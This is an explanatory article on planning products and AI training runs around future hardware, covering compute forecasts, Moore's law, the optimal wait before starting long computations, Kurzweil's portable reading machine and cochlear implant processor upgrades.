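# Designing products today for hardware that will exist years later

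## Why designers aim at machines that do not exist yet

Designing for future hardware means planning a product around computers or chips that nobody can buy yet. Developers do this when a product takes so long to build that today's parts will be old before it is ready. Earlier examples include video game consoles and the reading machine for blind people that Raymond Kurzweil's team built in the 1970s. The companies that build the largest AI models now do this routinely. They commit money to data centres years ahead and have to prepare for abilities that their models do not have yet.

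Suppose a product takes four years to build, and the computing power a fixed sum buys grows by 50% a year. By launch, the same money buys about five times as much power (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). A product designed for the parts on sale at the start would use only a fifth of that. The team could design for the faster machine instead, but then it would have nothing to run the product on for most of the project. And if hardware improved by only 20% a year, customers at launch would have about twice the original power, so the product would run too slowly to be worth buying, or not run at all.

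In *Inventing Is a Lot Like Surfing*, an interview in Invention & Technology from about 2002, the inventor Kurzweil said that most projects fail because of timing rather than engineering. They come before the technology or the market is ready, or after the opportunity has passed. Kurzweil recommended asking at the outset what computers and sales channels would be like in three or five years. Kurzweil gave no figures for the claim, and had some reason to rate forecasting highly, having by then also written books of technological forecasts.

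### Lead time, target date and price-performance

Lead time is the time between starting a piece of work and having it ready for use. The target date is the date for which a team designs a product, a training run or a protective measure. A plan needs both, and either can be wrong. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, set out to build an automated way of finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model past its protections. It wanted the method to match everything that outside participants in its reward programme could find, and set a target date of 1 January 2027. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October 2026, after less than eight months instead of the ten and a half it had allowed. Anthropic had warned at the start that this was a research problem and progress might be hard to predict.

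Price-performance is how much computation a fixed sum of money buys. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, a rate that doubles price-performance every 1.7 years. The uncertainty range is 36% to 66% a year, and the gap widens as growth compounds. Over four years, price-performance would multiply by 3.4 at the low end and by 7.6 at the high end. These figures use peak performance from specification sheets, and performance on real tasks can differ considerably.

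The best-known forecast of this kind is Moore's law. In *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965), then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, examined how many components a chip should hold to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components lowers the cost of each one until so many chips come out faulty that the cost rises again. Moore reported that the cheapest number had roughly doubled every year, to about 50 in 1965. He projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975, but called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain".

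According to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's short history of the law, the projection held even though Moore had based it on only five data points. In 1975 he revised the future rate from doubling every year to doubling every two years, which makes a large difference to anyone with a long lead time. Over four years, doubling every year gives sixteen times as many components, while doubling every two years gives four times as many; over ten years, the figures are about 1,000 and 32. The museum also calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip engineers treated it as a schedule and worked to keep to it. Their effort is partly why designers of other products could rely on the forecast.

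### What AI companies have to forecast

A training run is the weeks or months of computation in which a company makes an AI model. Software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model does well on examples. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026) estimated the computing cost of a leading run at about $500 million and projected that the next generation would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion.

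Compute is the computing power used to build or run a model. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, and the largest runs have probably used more than 10^26 of them. Bengio and colleagues report that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Chips have improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year for the same money, so most of the difference has to come from bigger budgets and longer runs. A forecast of future training runs therefore depends at least as much on spending as on chips.

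A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a widely used version:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training data. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to past training runs. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a planner who knows how much compute a future data centre will supply can work out how large a model it could train and what error to expect. But Bengio and colleagues note that researchers cannot reliably predict when a particular ability will appear, even while overall performance improves steadily.

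Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that a more efficient method counts as more compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in a footnote that tripling both compute and algorithmic efficiency increases effective compute ninefold. Ho and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations of language models between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of roughly 5 to 14 months.

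Forecasts that project compute and algorithms as separate trends and multiply them may be too high, because algorithmic progress may depend on growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that 88% of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from the move to the transformer (the network design behind most current language models) and a better balance between model size and data. Both changes improve efficiency more in larger training runs. If that is right, algorithmic progress would slow once compute stopped growing, and the forecast would overestimate both.

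Companies that only use AI models see prices fall faster than companies that buy chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell five- to tenfold a year. Hardware, algorithms and market forces all contributed. If the designers of an app built on a language model looked only at chip prices, they would badly underestimate what they could afford in three years.

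In AI safety, a capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company says it needs stronger protections. In September 2026, for instance, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

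A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. Some apply to how people use the model, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons, or monitoring that catches misuse. Others protect the weights, since a thief who copies them can run the model without any filter.

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, an organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, lists twelve companies that have one. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to write, publish and follow one. Anthropic (2026) describes its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as an attempt to deal with risks that do not exist when the company writes the policy but could emerge rapidly. A console maker faces a similar problem when it designs for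 a chip that does not exist yet.

### Two directions of error

A forecast is too slow if the hardware or capability arrives sooner than predicted, and too fast if it arrives later or never. The same trend can produce both errors within a couple of years. In Epoch AI's figures, price-performance grew only about 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, because buyers were still spending mainly on one generation of chips. A forecast of 49% a year was too fast for that period. A forecast of 6% a year from then on would have been much too slow, because a new generation took over and by the end of 2025 a dollar bought more than twice as much performance as in mid-2024.

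The two errors can have different costs. For example, a company might expect to finish a model in July 2029 that can give dangerous help with chemistry, and schedule a filter for the same month. If the filter is ready first, keeping it up to date costs $100,000 a month until the model is finished. If the model is ready first, holding it back costs $30 million a month in lost sales.

If the model arrives six months later than forecast, the company spends $600,000 maintaining a filter it does not need yet. If the model arrives six months early, the company would lose $180 million by waiting for the filter, 300 times as much. It could instead release the model without the filter, but that would expose other people to the danger.

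The likeliest date is then a poor target date for the filter. Inventory planners have a standard rule for such cases, which they call the newsvendor problem. If each month of being early costs c_early and each month of being late costs c_late, the cheapest plan on average leaves this probability of being late:

c_early / (c_early + c_late)

With the numbers above, that is 0.1 / 30.1, or about 0.3%. The company should therefore have its filter ready early enough that it sees only about a 1 in 300 chance of the model arriving first. If the two monthly costs were swapped, the company should start very late under the same rule. The rule assumes that costs build up evenly each month and that the company can put a realistic probability on an unusually early arrival. The second assumption is harder to meet because forecasters have seen few such arrivals to learn from.

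### Four questions for every case

The damage from a wrong date depends on who controls the hardware schedule, what the designers can still change late in development, and the consequences of being early or late.

Most product makers have no say over the schedule. Kurzweil's comparison with surfing fits them, because a surfer can't choose when the wave comes. A console maker has more influence, since it commissions its own machine and can give game studios development kits, early hardware that stands in for the finished console. An AI company chooses when to start a training run and when to release the result, and it can hold a model back. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up. But no company sets its rivals'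 dates. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the whole field to slow down enough to proceed safely, partly through legislation, but he rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable.

Products differ just as much in how late a team can change them. Programmers can replace a piece of software the week before launch, and often afterwards. A chip can hardly be changed once the factory starts making it. With AI models, a company can retune a filter every day but cannot take back weights it has let the public download. Written policies are easy to change, and Anthropic had issued nine versions of its own by July 2026.

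Starting early costs money, and the team may build the wrong thing because it has to guess at details it could have looked up if it had started later. Bengio and colleagues describe a version of this problem for governments, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act before the evidence is conclusive, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. In the invented example, the filter was cheap to have early only because the company already knew which danger to filter for.

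A late product usually loses sales. When a console misses its season, customers go to a competitor, and the maker bears most of the loss. When a safeguard is late and the model is released without it, much of the harm falls on people who had no part in choosing the target date, and no later version may be able to repair that harm.

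## Deciding whether to start now or wait

Someone with a long computation to run can start it on today's machine, or wait and buy a faster one. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) works out when waiting gives the result sooner. The paper is partly a joke, and "slacking" is its word for waiting, but the mathematics is sound and later work on AI training uses the same calculation.

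### The 26-month rule

Suppose that the computing speed a fixed budget buys doubles every 18 months, and that a job would take T months on a machine bought today. After a wait of t months a new machine is 2^(t/18) times as fast, so the job finishes at month

t + T · 2^(−t/18)

Each month of waiting delays the start by a month but also shortens the computation, at first by T × (ln 2)/18 months, where T is its length in months on today's hardware. Waiting leads to an earlier finish only if that saving is more than a month, which requires T to be more than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. Shorter jobs should start immediately.

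With a longer job, the team should wait until a machine on sale could do the work in 26 months, and then start. Setting the derivative of the finishing date to zero gives the best wait:

t = 26 · ln(T/26)

The best wait for a 60-month job is 21.7 months. By then a new machine is 2.3 times as fast and can do the work in 26 months, so the job finishes at month 47.7, about a year earlier than if it had started on the first day. In an example from Gottbrath and colleagues, the best wait for a 41.2-month job is one year, which saves 3.25 months. The saving shrinks quickly for shorter jobs, to about nine days for a 30-month job.

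### If machines improve at a different rate

The 21.7-month wait depends on a forecast that machine speed will double every 18 months. The team with the 60-month job could wait that long and find that machines had improved at a different rate.

| Actual doubling time | Finish after waiting 21.7 months | Finish after the best wait for that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | month 38.8 | month 38.8 (wait 21.5) |
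| 18 months | month 47.7 | month 47.7 (wait 21.7) |
| 24 months | month 53.8 | month 53.7 (wait 19.0) |
| 36 months | month 61.2 | month 59.4 (wait 7.5) |
| No improvement | month 81.7 | month 60 (no wait) |

A team that starts at once finishes at month 60 in every row. If the doubling really takes 36 months, the team that waited finishes at month 61.2. The break-even point is a doubling time of about 33 months.

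If speed doubles every year, faster than forecast, the team has still waited almost exactly the right time. If it doubles only every 36 months, the team loses 1.2 months by waiting, compared with a gain of more than 12 if the forecast was right. A team that thought the forecast rate and the 36-month rate equally likely should therefore still wait. The serious risk is that progress nearly stops, because then the team loses almost the whole wait.

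A team can limit that loss by watching prices while it waits. With a 36-month doubling time, machines would be 26% faster after a year instead of the expected 59%. A team that noticed this and started then would finish at month 59.6, slightly sooner than if it had started at once. The team can do this only because it has not bought anything yet.

The formula also treats progress as smooth, while new chips arrive in generations. If the next machine is k times as fast and goes on sale in w months, waiting for it pays when

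w < T · (1 − 1/k)

Waiting for a machine twice as fast saves time only if the wait is shorter than half the job's length on current hardware. So even a 12-month job can be worth postponing, although under the 26-month rule the team would start it immediately. If the new chip arrives in three months as planned, the job finishes at month 9. But if the chip slips by four months, the job finishes at month 13, a month later than if the team had started immediately.

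Sometimes the same money buys less after a wait. Tom's Hardware's *USD1,000 bought an RTX 5080 in November 2025* reported that a few months later $1,000 bought only the next card down, the RTX 5070 Ti, and that graphics cards cost 15% more on average worldwide. Starting from November somewhat exaggerates the increase, because prices were at their lowest then, according to TechSpot's *GPU Pricing Update*, which compared the cheapest cards in stock in ten regions in November 2025 and February 2026.

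Companies that rent chips were also surprised. The rent for Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip, rose by nearly 60% in a year, according to 星島日報 (Sing Tao Daily) in *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026). The market then seems to have turned, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Someone who put off a job in late 2025 hoping for cheaper rent would have paid more for most of the following year.

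### The longest sensible training run

In *The longest training run* (2022), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI applied the same trade-off to AI. They fixed the deadline and the budget and looked for the start date that gives the most computation, whereas Gottbrath's group had fixed the amount of work and looked for the earliest finish.

If price-performance grows at a continuous rate g per year, a dollar spent on chips at time S buys speed in proportion to e^(gS). The total computation by the deadline is then proportional to

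e^(gS) · (deadline − S)

Chips improve at a rate of g per year, so starting slightly later means better chips but leaves less time for the run. The two effects balance when the remaining time is 1/g, so that is the best length for the run, whatever the deadline. Gottbrath's 26 months is 1/g for chips that double in speed every 18 months, since g is then (ln 2)/18 per month.

Sevilla and colleagues first considered better chips alone. Price-performance was then doubling every 2.46 years, so the growth rate g was 0.281 and the best run length was 3.55 years. But a run that starts later can also use better algorithms, and the two growth rates add. They used a 2020 estimate that algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year, which makes g = 0.541. The sum is 0.822, and the best length falls to 1.22 years. They concluded that longer runs would do worse than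 runs that began later with better chips and methods.

*Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027* (Emberson and Edelman, 2025) estimates that developers would do better to start later than to plan a training run longer than about 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI's data on 38 of the largest language models since 2020 show training times growing about 1.4-fold a year. On that trend, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop lengthening, developers will have to add chips faster or accept slower growth in compute.

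The revision came almost entirely from the estimate for algorithms, which rose from 1.7-fold to threefold a year. That change alone shortens the limit from 14.6 months to 8.7. The estimate for hardware rose only from 1.32-fold to 1.35-fold a year, which on its own would have shortened the limit to 14.3 months. The older algorithm figure came from image recognition, while the new one agrees with what Ho and colleagues had found for language models. A company that had planned a 14-month run using the 2022 figures would have found its plan out of date because researchers had remeasured past progress.

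### How far the estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Researchers still disagree about this number, and more widely than before. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, who had worked on the 2022 analysis, gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) had estimated about ninefold for the most efficient models, with a range from threefold to fortyfold. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found only about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed.

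Putting each estimate into the 1/g formula, with hardware at 1.35-fold a year throughout, gives very different limits.

| Estimate used | Algorithmic progress per year | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 15.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 1.7× | 14.3 months |
| Emberson and Edelman | 3× | 8.6 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9× | 4.8 months |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10× | 4.6 months |

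Ho's interval alone runs from 12.1 months down to 2.8. The hardware figure matters much less. Using Epoch AI's current estimate of 49% a year for chips would lower the threefold row from 8.6 months to 8.0.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Ho includes gains from better training data and from the further training that developers do after the main run, while Gundlach deliberately holds the data fixed. A company that starts later can usually get better data as well as better algorithms, so Ho's broader measure fits this decision better, but it is harder to estimate. Ho points out that researchers often do not know how much compute a model used, and that benchmarks stop being useful too quickly to show long trends.

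Teams training small models have less reason to wait, because the main algorithmic gains seem to be larger in bigger training runs. For very small runs (about 10^16 operations), *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold it gives for hardware. Large gains are also rare, so even a large developer could wait a year and get only small refinements.

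Fortunately, a run of the wrong length wastes less than the table might suggest. If x is the actual length divided by the best one, the run gets this fraction of the largest possible amount of effective compute:

x · e^(1−x)

A run half as long as the best length still achieves 82% of the best result, and one twice as long achieves 74%. If a company relied on the 2022 estimate for algorithms and chose a 14.3-month run when the best length was 8.6 months, it would lose about 14%, which is unwelcome but not ruinous for a project of that size.

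### What the model assumes

AI companies' budgets keep growing, which is another reason to wait. The basic version of Sevilla and colleagues' model assumes a fixed budget. With growing budgets and better chips, the best length for a training run is 9.1 months. Including better algorithms shortens it to 6.5 months.

Those figures also depend on the company buying all its chips at the start and keeping them until the end. If it can add chips during the run as money comes in, it no longer has to wait for a bigger budget, and the limit for better chips alone goes back to about 3.6 years. Better algorithms may still be worth waiting for, because the training method may stay more or less fixed once the run has begun. Including them lowers the limit to 10.2 months, a case that Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026. Emberson and Edelman left growing budgets out of their main estimate because they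 think engineers can add newly bought chips partway through.

Changing a project partway through has its own drawbacks. A new chip may have more memory or handle numbers differently, so that a model designed for the old chip runs inefficiently on it. While training a system to play the video game Dota 2, OpenAI's engineers upgraded it repeatedly. They later trained a new version from scratch with the final code. The new version needed 20% as much training and beat the old one 98% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the engineers could write the final code only because of what they had learned during the first run.

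The fixed deadline is easier to question, because a developer may let a run continue for another two months if the model is still improving. Sevilla and colleagues answer that many companies start runs at different times, and that in any quarter the model with the most compute will come from the company whose run was closest to the best length. That holds only if the companies have similar budgets. A run of half the best length still gets 82% of the compute, so a company with a quarter more money could run for half as long and still use more compute than its rivals.

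Sevilla and colleagues also assumed that companies buy their chips, and in effect charged the whole price to a single training run. But a company can use the same chips for its next model or rent them out. A company that rents its chips from others has good reason to start very late and use a great many of them for a short time, as Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge. How short the run can be depends on how many chips the company can get at once and how well the training divides among them.

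In 2023, students mentored by Epoch researchers tested the model against 95 past training runs. The longest had taken six months, which was consistent with every limit proposed by then except the shortest, 5.4 months. But developers did not seem to choose their starting dates as the model implied. The average run used a chip that had come out two and a half years earlier, which roughly halved the computing speed each dollar bought. Longer runs did not use worse chips than shorter runs from the same year, as they should have if developers were weighing a longer run against better hardware. Some developers said that chips and algorithms improved too unpredictably to plan around.

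The students also found that longer runs got more compute per dollar, and took this as further evidence against the model. This is weaker evidence than the old chips, because compute per dollar is speed per dollar multiplied by time, and runs well below the best length would show the same pattern.

Epoch conceded in a reply that developers mostly weigh how much a model is still improving against the attention and customers they lose by releasing it later, but maintained that a limit of about a year should still roughly hold. Treating that limit as a ceiling on run length seems reasonable. The evidence for it is thin, however, because no run in the data lasted longer than six months, so the data barely test a one-year limit.

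### Work to start immediately

All these calculations concern work that goes faster on a better machine. A project usually includes other work too, and the team can do much of it during the wait.

Suppose the 60-month computation needs a program that takes 20 months to write. If the programmers start today, they finish before the team buys its computer at month 21.7, and the results still arrive at month 47.7. If they start at month 21.7, the program is ready at month 41.7. The team could wait until then to buy a faster computer and get the results at month 53.8. If it instead buys the computer at month 21.7 and leaves it idle until the program is ready, the results arrive at month 67.7.

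If the program takes 30 months to write, the programmers should still start today, and the team should buy the computer when they finish. The results then come at month 48.9, only about a month later than the best date, because the faster machine makes up for most of the extra wait.

AI developers do a lot of this kind of preparation. OpenAI spent about two years preparing GPT-4.5, far longer than the 8.6 months that Emberson and Edelman give for a training run. Building a gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much power as a million American homes, takes 2.1 years according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The largest projects may take longer, since Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing capacity adds about a year of lead time. A company that waits for the next chip before it starts building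 will have no data centre ready when the chip arrives.

A company that waits may be able to run fewer experiments before its final training run, because it can learn from what its rivals have done. Epoch AI looked for this effect in the accounts of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax had put a larger share of its research compute into final training runs, as one would expect of a company that was catching up, but Z.ai had not. A comparison of only three companies is too little evidence to justify waiting.

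Some computing jobs also gain little from new hardware. Single processors no longer get faster as rapidly as they once did, so much of the improvement has come from using more of them at once, which does not help with steps that have to happen one after another. Research teams can run into the same limit. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up the work and combining the results.

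Many tests take just as long on faster hardware. A trial of how a misuse filter performs over three months of real use takes three months on any chip. A company can run the trial on an existing model and find out early which harmless requests the filter blocks by mistake, although it will have to test again when the new model is ready.

Programming is a less certain example now than in 1999, because AI has made some of it much faster. Epoch AI found that on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier, contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged code that would have taken very high effort. A team that expects this to continue might sensibly wait six months before a routine conversion of old code. It would still have to find out what its users need and book people for its trials, both of which it can do now.

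## Designing around parts that can be replaced later: reading machines and implants

Programmers can begin before the computer they need exists, as long as the finished program can run on whatever hardware goes on sale later. Raymond Kurzweil's team developed a portable reading machine for blind people this way. The team spent about four years writing the software, and bought the camera and computer as ordinary consumer products once they were good enough.

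### The 1976 machine and the 2002 forecast

Kurzweil's first reading machine, introduced in January 1976, scanned a printed page, recognised the letters and read the text aloud. The team already had software that recognised letters in any typeface. But according to the trade magazine Electronic Design, it had to build the kind of flatbed scanner it needed and a full text-to-speech synthesiser, because neither existed yet. The finished device was about the size of a washing machine. In *The Kurzweil-National Federation of the Blind Reader*, Gashel (2006) recalls that the National Federation of the Blind, an American membership organisation, helped to test it and found the money for six early units at $50,000 each.

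Later versions cost about $22,000 in the early 1980s, according to the American Foundation for the Blind. By 2006 a blind person could buy reading software for an ordinary computer for just under $1,000 and add a cheap scanner. All of this equipment stayed on a desk, so it didn't help with reading a menu at a restaurant or a receipt at a cash machine.

*The Singularity* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes how Kurzweil built mathematical models of trends in computing, communications, data storage and miniaturisation, and used them to judge when a product would become possible. Electronic Design reports that in 2002 he predicted that affordable hardware for a portable reader would be feasible by 2006. He expected the software to take close to four years, so work on it had to start straight away. This matches the result of the wait-or-start calculation for programming.

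The finished product gives a rough check on the trend behind the forecast. The 2006 reader cost about a fourteenth as much as the 1976 machine and could execute about 500 million instructions a second, compared with 250,000. Ignoring inflation, speed per dollar had therefore risen nearly 29,000-fold in thirty years, or doubled about every two years. At that rate, it would have quadrupled between 2002 and 2006. The 2006 reader took about 30 seconds to start reading a page aloud. If most of that delay was computation, a 2002 handheld at the same price would have needed about two minutes, a long wait for everyday uses such as reading a menu.

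Accounts of the forecast differ. AFB's *A Product of Innovation and Collaboration* (2006) dates it to 2001 and says Kurzweil expected a portable reader in four to five years. Kendrick's *A Reading Machine In Your Pocket* (2008), which reports on a later version that ran on a phone, says Kurzweil said in 2002 that a pocket-sized machine could be ready within six years. He may well have made more than one forecast. But all three accounts were written after the event, and in each the forecast comes true with the product that had just come out.

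An interview from the middle of the project is better evidence. In March 2004 Kurzweil told AccessWorld, AFB's technology magazine, that he hoped to start testing in 2005 and have a working model in 2006. Wide testing seems to have begun only in March 2006, but the reader went on sale on 1 July that year. So the team did set a target of 2006 at least two years ahead, and met it.

### What the team did during the wait

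A flatbed scanner makes character recognition much easier because it holds the page flat and lights it evenly. Earlier handheld scanners had failed because blind users could not move them straight across a page. A digital camera avoids that problem by capturing the whole page at once, but the photograph may be unevenly lit, rotated, out of focus or taken at an odd angle. Kurzweil's team therefore had to write new recognition software that could handle these flaws.

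The user also had to aim a camera without seeing the viewfinder, so the team created a spoken "field of view report". The user pressed a button, the camera took a trial picture, and three to five seconds later the reader announced which edges of the page were visible and how much of the picture the page filled. A user who heard that the top, bottom and left edges were visible would move the camera a little to the right and try again.

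About 500 members of the Federation tried the reader in their daily lives before the launch. They photographed menus, medicine packets and credit-card bills, and many of the pictures went into a 21-gigabyte database that the developers used to test later versions. More than half of the testers bought their units. Others returned theirs because they could not learn to aim them, found the buttons too small, or did not need the machine enough to pay for it.

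AccessWorld's *Reading by Hand*, a laboratory review from 2006, shows how far the software had come. The reviewer had been one of the testers, but also had a group of blind and partially sighted school students rate the results. They gave 5 out of 5 for plain black print on white paper, which the machine read about as well as a desktop scanner. Product packages got 3.5, partly because the machine read curved surfaces poorly, and the testers often cut the labels off cans. White print on dark blue got 2. Faster hardware alone would not have fixed these faults, so four years was, if anything, rather short for the software.

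### The price of using mass-market parts

The reader combined a Canon camera and a Fujitsu-Siemens handheld computer in one case. It cost $3,495, and Kurzweil, its developer, estimated that a custom-built device would have cost $20,000. A custom device probably would have cost more, because a camera maker can spread its design costs over far more buyers than a company selling only to blind people can.

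In return, the team had to accept devices that other companies had designed for other people and had not meant to be rebuilt. Kurzweil called overriding the controls and replacing them with spoken ones a real programming challenge. The case had to charge both devices and carry signals between them. In the finished product, the handheld's speakers were too quiet for a noisy restaurant, and users could not type file names because the device had no keyboard.

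The buyer took on some risk too. The price included a year of software upgrades but no new hardware, and *Reading by Hand* already predicted that the software would move to a mobile phone once phone cameras were more powerful and could focus automatically. In January 2008, nineteen months after the launch, Kurzweil and Gashel announced a version for the Nokia N82, a four-ounce phone. Buyers who had paid $3,495 for the original still had a working reader, but they could now get a smaller one for about $2,000.

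With this design, an error in the forecast would have done the developers fairly little harm. If suitable cameras had arrived two years late, the team would have had finished software and nothing to sell it on, which is expensive for a small company, but it could have kept improving the software in the meantime. If the cameras had arrived early, blind people would have had to wait for the software. Nobody would have lost an ability they already had in either case.

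### Forecasts that came too soon

Kurzweil did not always get the date right. In October 2003, while the portable reader was in development, he predicted that such devices would be tiny by 2010. The Kurzweil Library's *The Future of Intelligent Technology and Its Impact on Disabilities* (2003) quotes him as expecting people to wear one on a lapel, where it would scan in all directions and translate what it read. The 2008 version was still a phone that the user pointed at a page.

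The forecast for the 2006 reader depended on two kinds of device already on sale becoming better and cheaper, and trend lines predict that kind of change quite well. The forecast for a lapel reader also depended on software that could find print anywhere in the surroundings before reading it. Kurzweil still described that as the next goal in 2006, and no one could tell from a chart of chip prices how long it would take.

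Critics say the method is well regarded because people remember its successes. John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, examined Kurzweil's record in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). Kurzweil had counted 108 predictions for 2009 in one of his books and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, meaning they would come true within a few years. Rennie objected that the scoring was too generous. For instance, Kurzweil had predicted that displays built into glasses would project images into people's eyes. He counted this as correct because some such displays existed, and argued that he had never said they would be common.

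A designer needs a stricter test than that. A company that built a product for people wearing such glasses in 2009 would have found almost no customers, however well the prediction scored. Rennie similarly argues that predictions about driverless cars and instant speech translation could have ruined a business that timed its products to them.

Kurzweil complained that his critics picked out a handful of failures from more than a hundred predictions. That is a fair objection to a list of seven mistakes, but it applies equally to a single success such as the reading machine. The reading machine is also unusual because Kurzweil's own team wrote the software and so could do a good deal to make the forecast come true. The case shows that the method can work over about four years for parts already on the market, but it is little evidence of how often the method works.

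### Cochlear implants: an old electrode and a new processor

A team that builds an implant cannot plan to replace every part when better ones arrive. A cochlear implant gives deaf people a sense of hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve with electrodes inside the inner ear. Surgeons insert these electrodes, and the patient may keep them for life. The microphone and the computer that turns sound into electrical signals sit outside the body in a sound processor, which a clinic can replace without surgery.

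Most of the progress has come in this external part. *Cochlear Implant Research and Development in the Twenty-first Century* (Carlyon and Goehring, 2021), a review of research since 2000, reports robust and sometimes large gains from directional microphones and noise reduction. In the first studies of microphones that adapt to the direction of the noise, users could understand speech at signal-to-noise ratios 3.7 to 16 decibels lower than before. An improvement of 3 decibels means coping with twice as much noise power. The gains depend on speech and noise coming from different directions. New ways of stimulating the nerve brought more modest improvements.

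People with very old implants have benefited too. In *Result on speech perception after conversion from Spectra® to Freedom®*, Magalhães, Goffi-Gomez and colleagues (2015) tested 17 Brazilian users of the Nucleus 22, an early implant with many electrodes. They replaced the external processor but kept the main stimulation settings the same. Average scores for recognising single words rose from 21% to 35%, and users could hear sounds about 16 decibels quieter. The study excluded people who seldom used their implants or could not understand speech with them, so the average patient might gain less. Still, the implanted electrodes could clearly support better hearing than the old processor had provided.

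The electrodes do set a limit. An implant may have 12 to 22 of them, but current spreads through the fluid in the inner ear, so neighbouring electrodes stimulate overlapping parts of the nerve. *Musical Sound Quality as a Function of the Number of Channels* cites earlier findings that users get only about 5 to 10 independent channels, although those studies involved older implants and surgical methods. Even with the best current algorithms, users have trouble understanding speech in moderate background noise. *Using Spectral Blurring to Assess Effects of Channel Interaction on Speech-in-Noise Perception* attributes this largely to interaction between the electrodes.

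The evidence is mixed on whether modern implants do much better than older ones. *Scalar position, dislocation analysis and outcome in CI reimplantation* followed patients whose implants had failed. The seventeen who received a newer model did not understand speech better than before. A modest gain could easily go undetected in a group that small, and an earlier study by Manrique-Huarte and colleagues found better word recognition in 64% of patients after a replacement. For now, there seems to be little reason to operate only to install a newer implant.

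The split between implant and processor has worked well, partly through luck. The early designers could not have known that microphones and noise reduction would bring the largest gains. If the main advance had been a finer set of electrodes, people with old implants would have needed another operation to benefit.

In 2025 the Australian manufacturer Cochlear announced Nexa, an implant whose internal software, or firmware, can be updated after surgery (Cochlear, 2025). The implant also stores the patient's settings, so a replacement processor can copy them. An update cannot add or move electrodes. Cochlear notes that the benefits depend on future advances becoming available, so buyers are paying partly for upgrades that nobody has designed yet.

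### When the old processor can no longer be repaired

A replaceable part helps only while someone still makes it and the patient can afford it. Cochlear sells each generation of processor for around ten years and supports it for about five more, so a patient can expect about five to 15 years of support, depending on how long the processor has been on sale when they get it. A child who receives an implant at ten and lives to eighty would need at least five processors to always have a supported one.

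Who pays for replacement processors depends on where the patient lives. When production of spare parts for the Nucleus 22 system ended in 2009, Brazil's health ministry authorised new processors for the system's users through the public health service. In Germany, clinicians are supposed to consider a new processor every six years (Lailach, Lenz and colleagues, 2023, *Value of patient-reported outcome measures*). Many older Australians had neither public nor private funding for a replacement.

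Incerti, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Clinical- and Cost-Effectiveness of Cochlear Implant Sound Processor Upgrades*, studied 304 cochlear implant users, with an average age of 77, who received new processors through a government programme. With a setting that suppresses noise from behind, they could understand speech in 4 to 8 decibels more noise than before. Without it, the gain was about 2 decibels. The test played noise from directly behind the listener, where the setting works best. Participants hardly used the setting in daily life. They had to switch it on by hand and spent most of their time in quiet places, partly because of the pandemic. They reported less effort and fatigue when listening, but the study had no control group.

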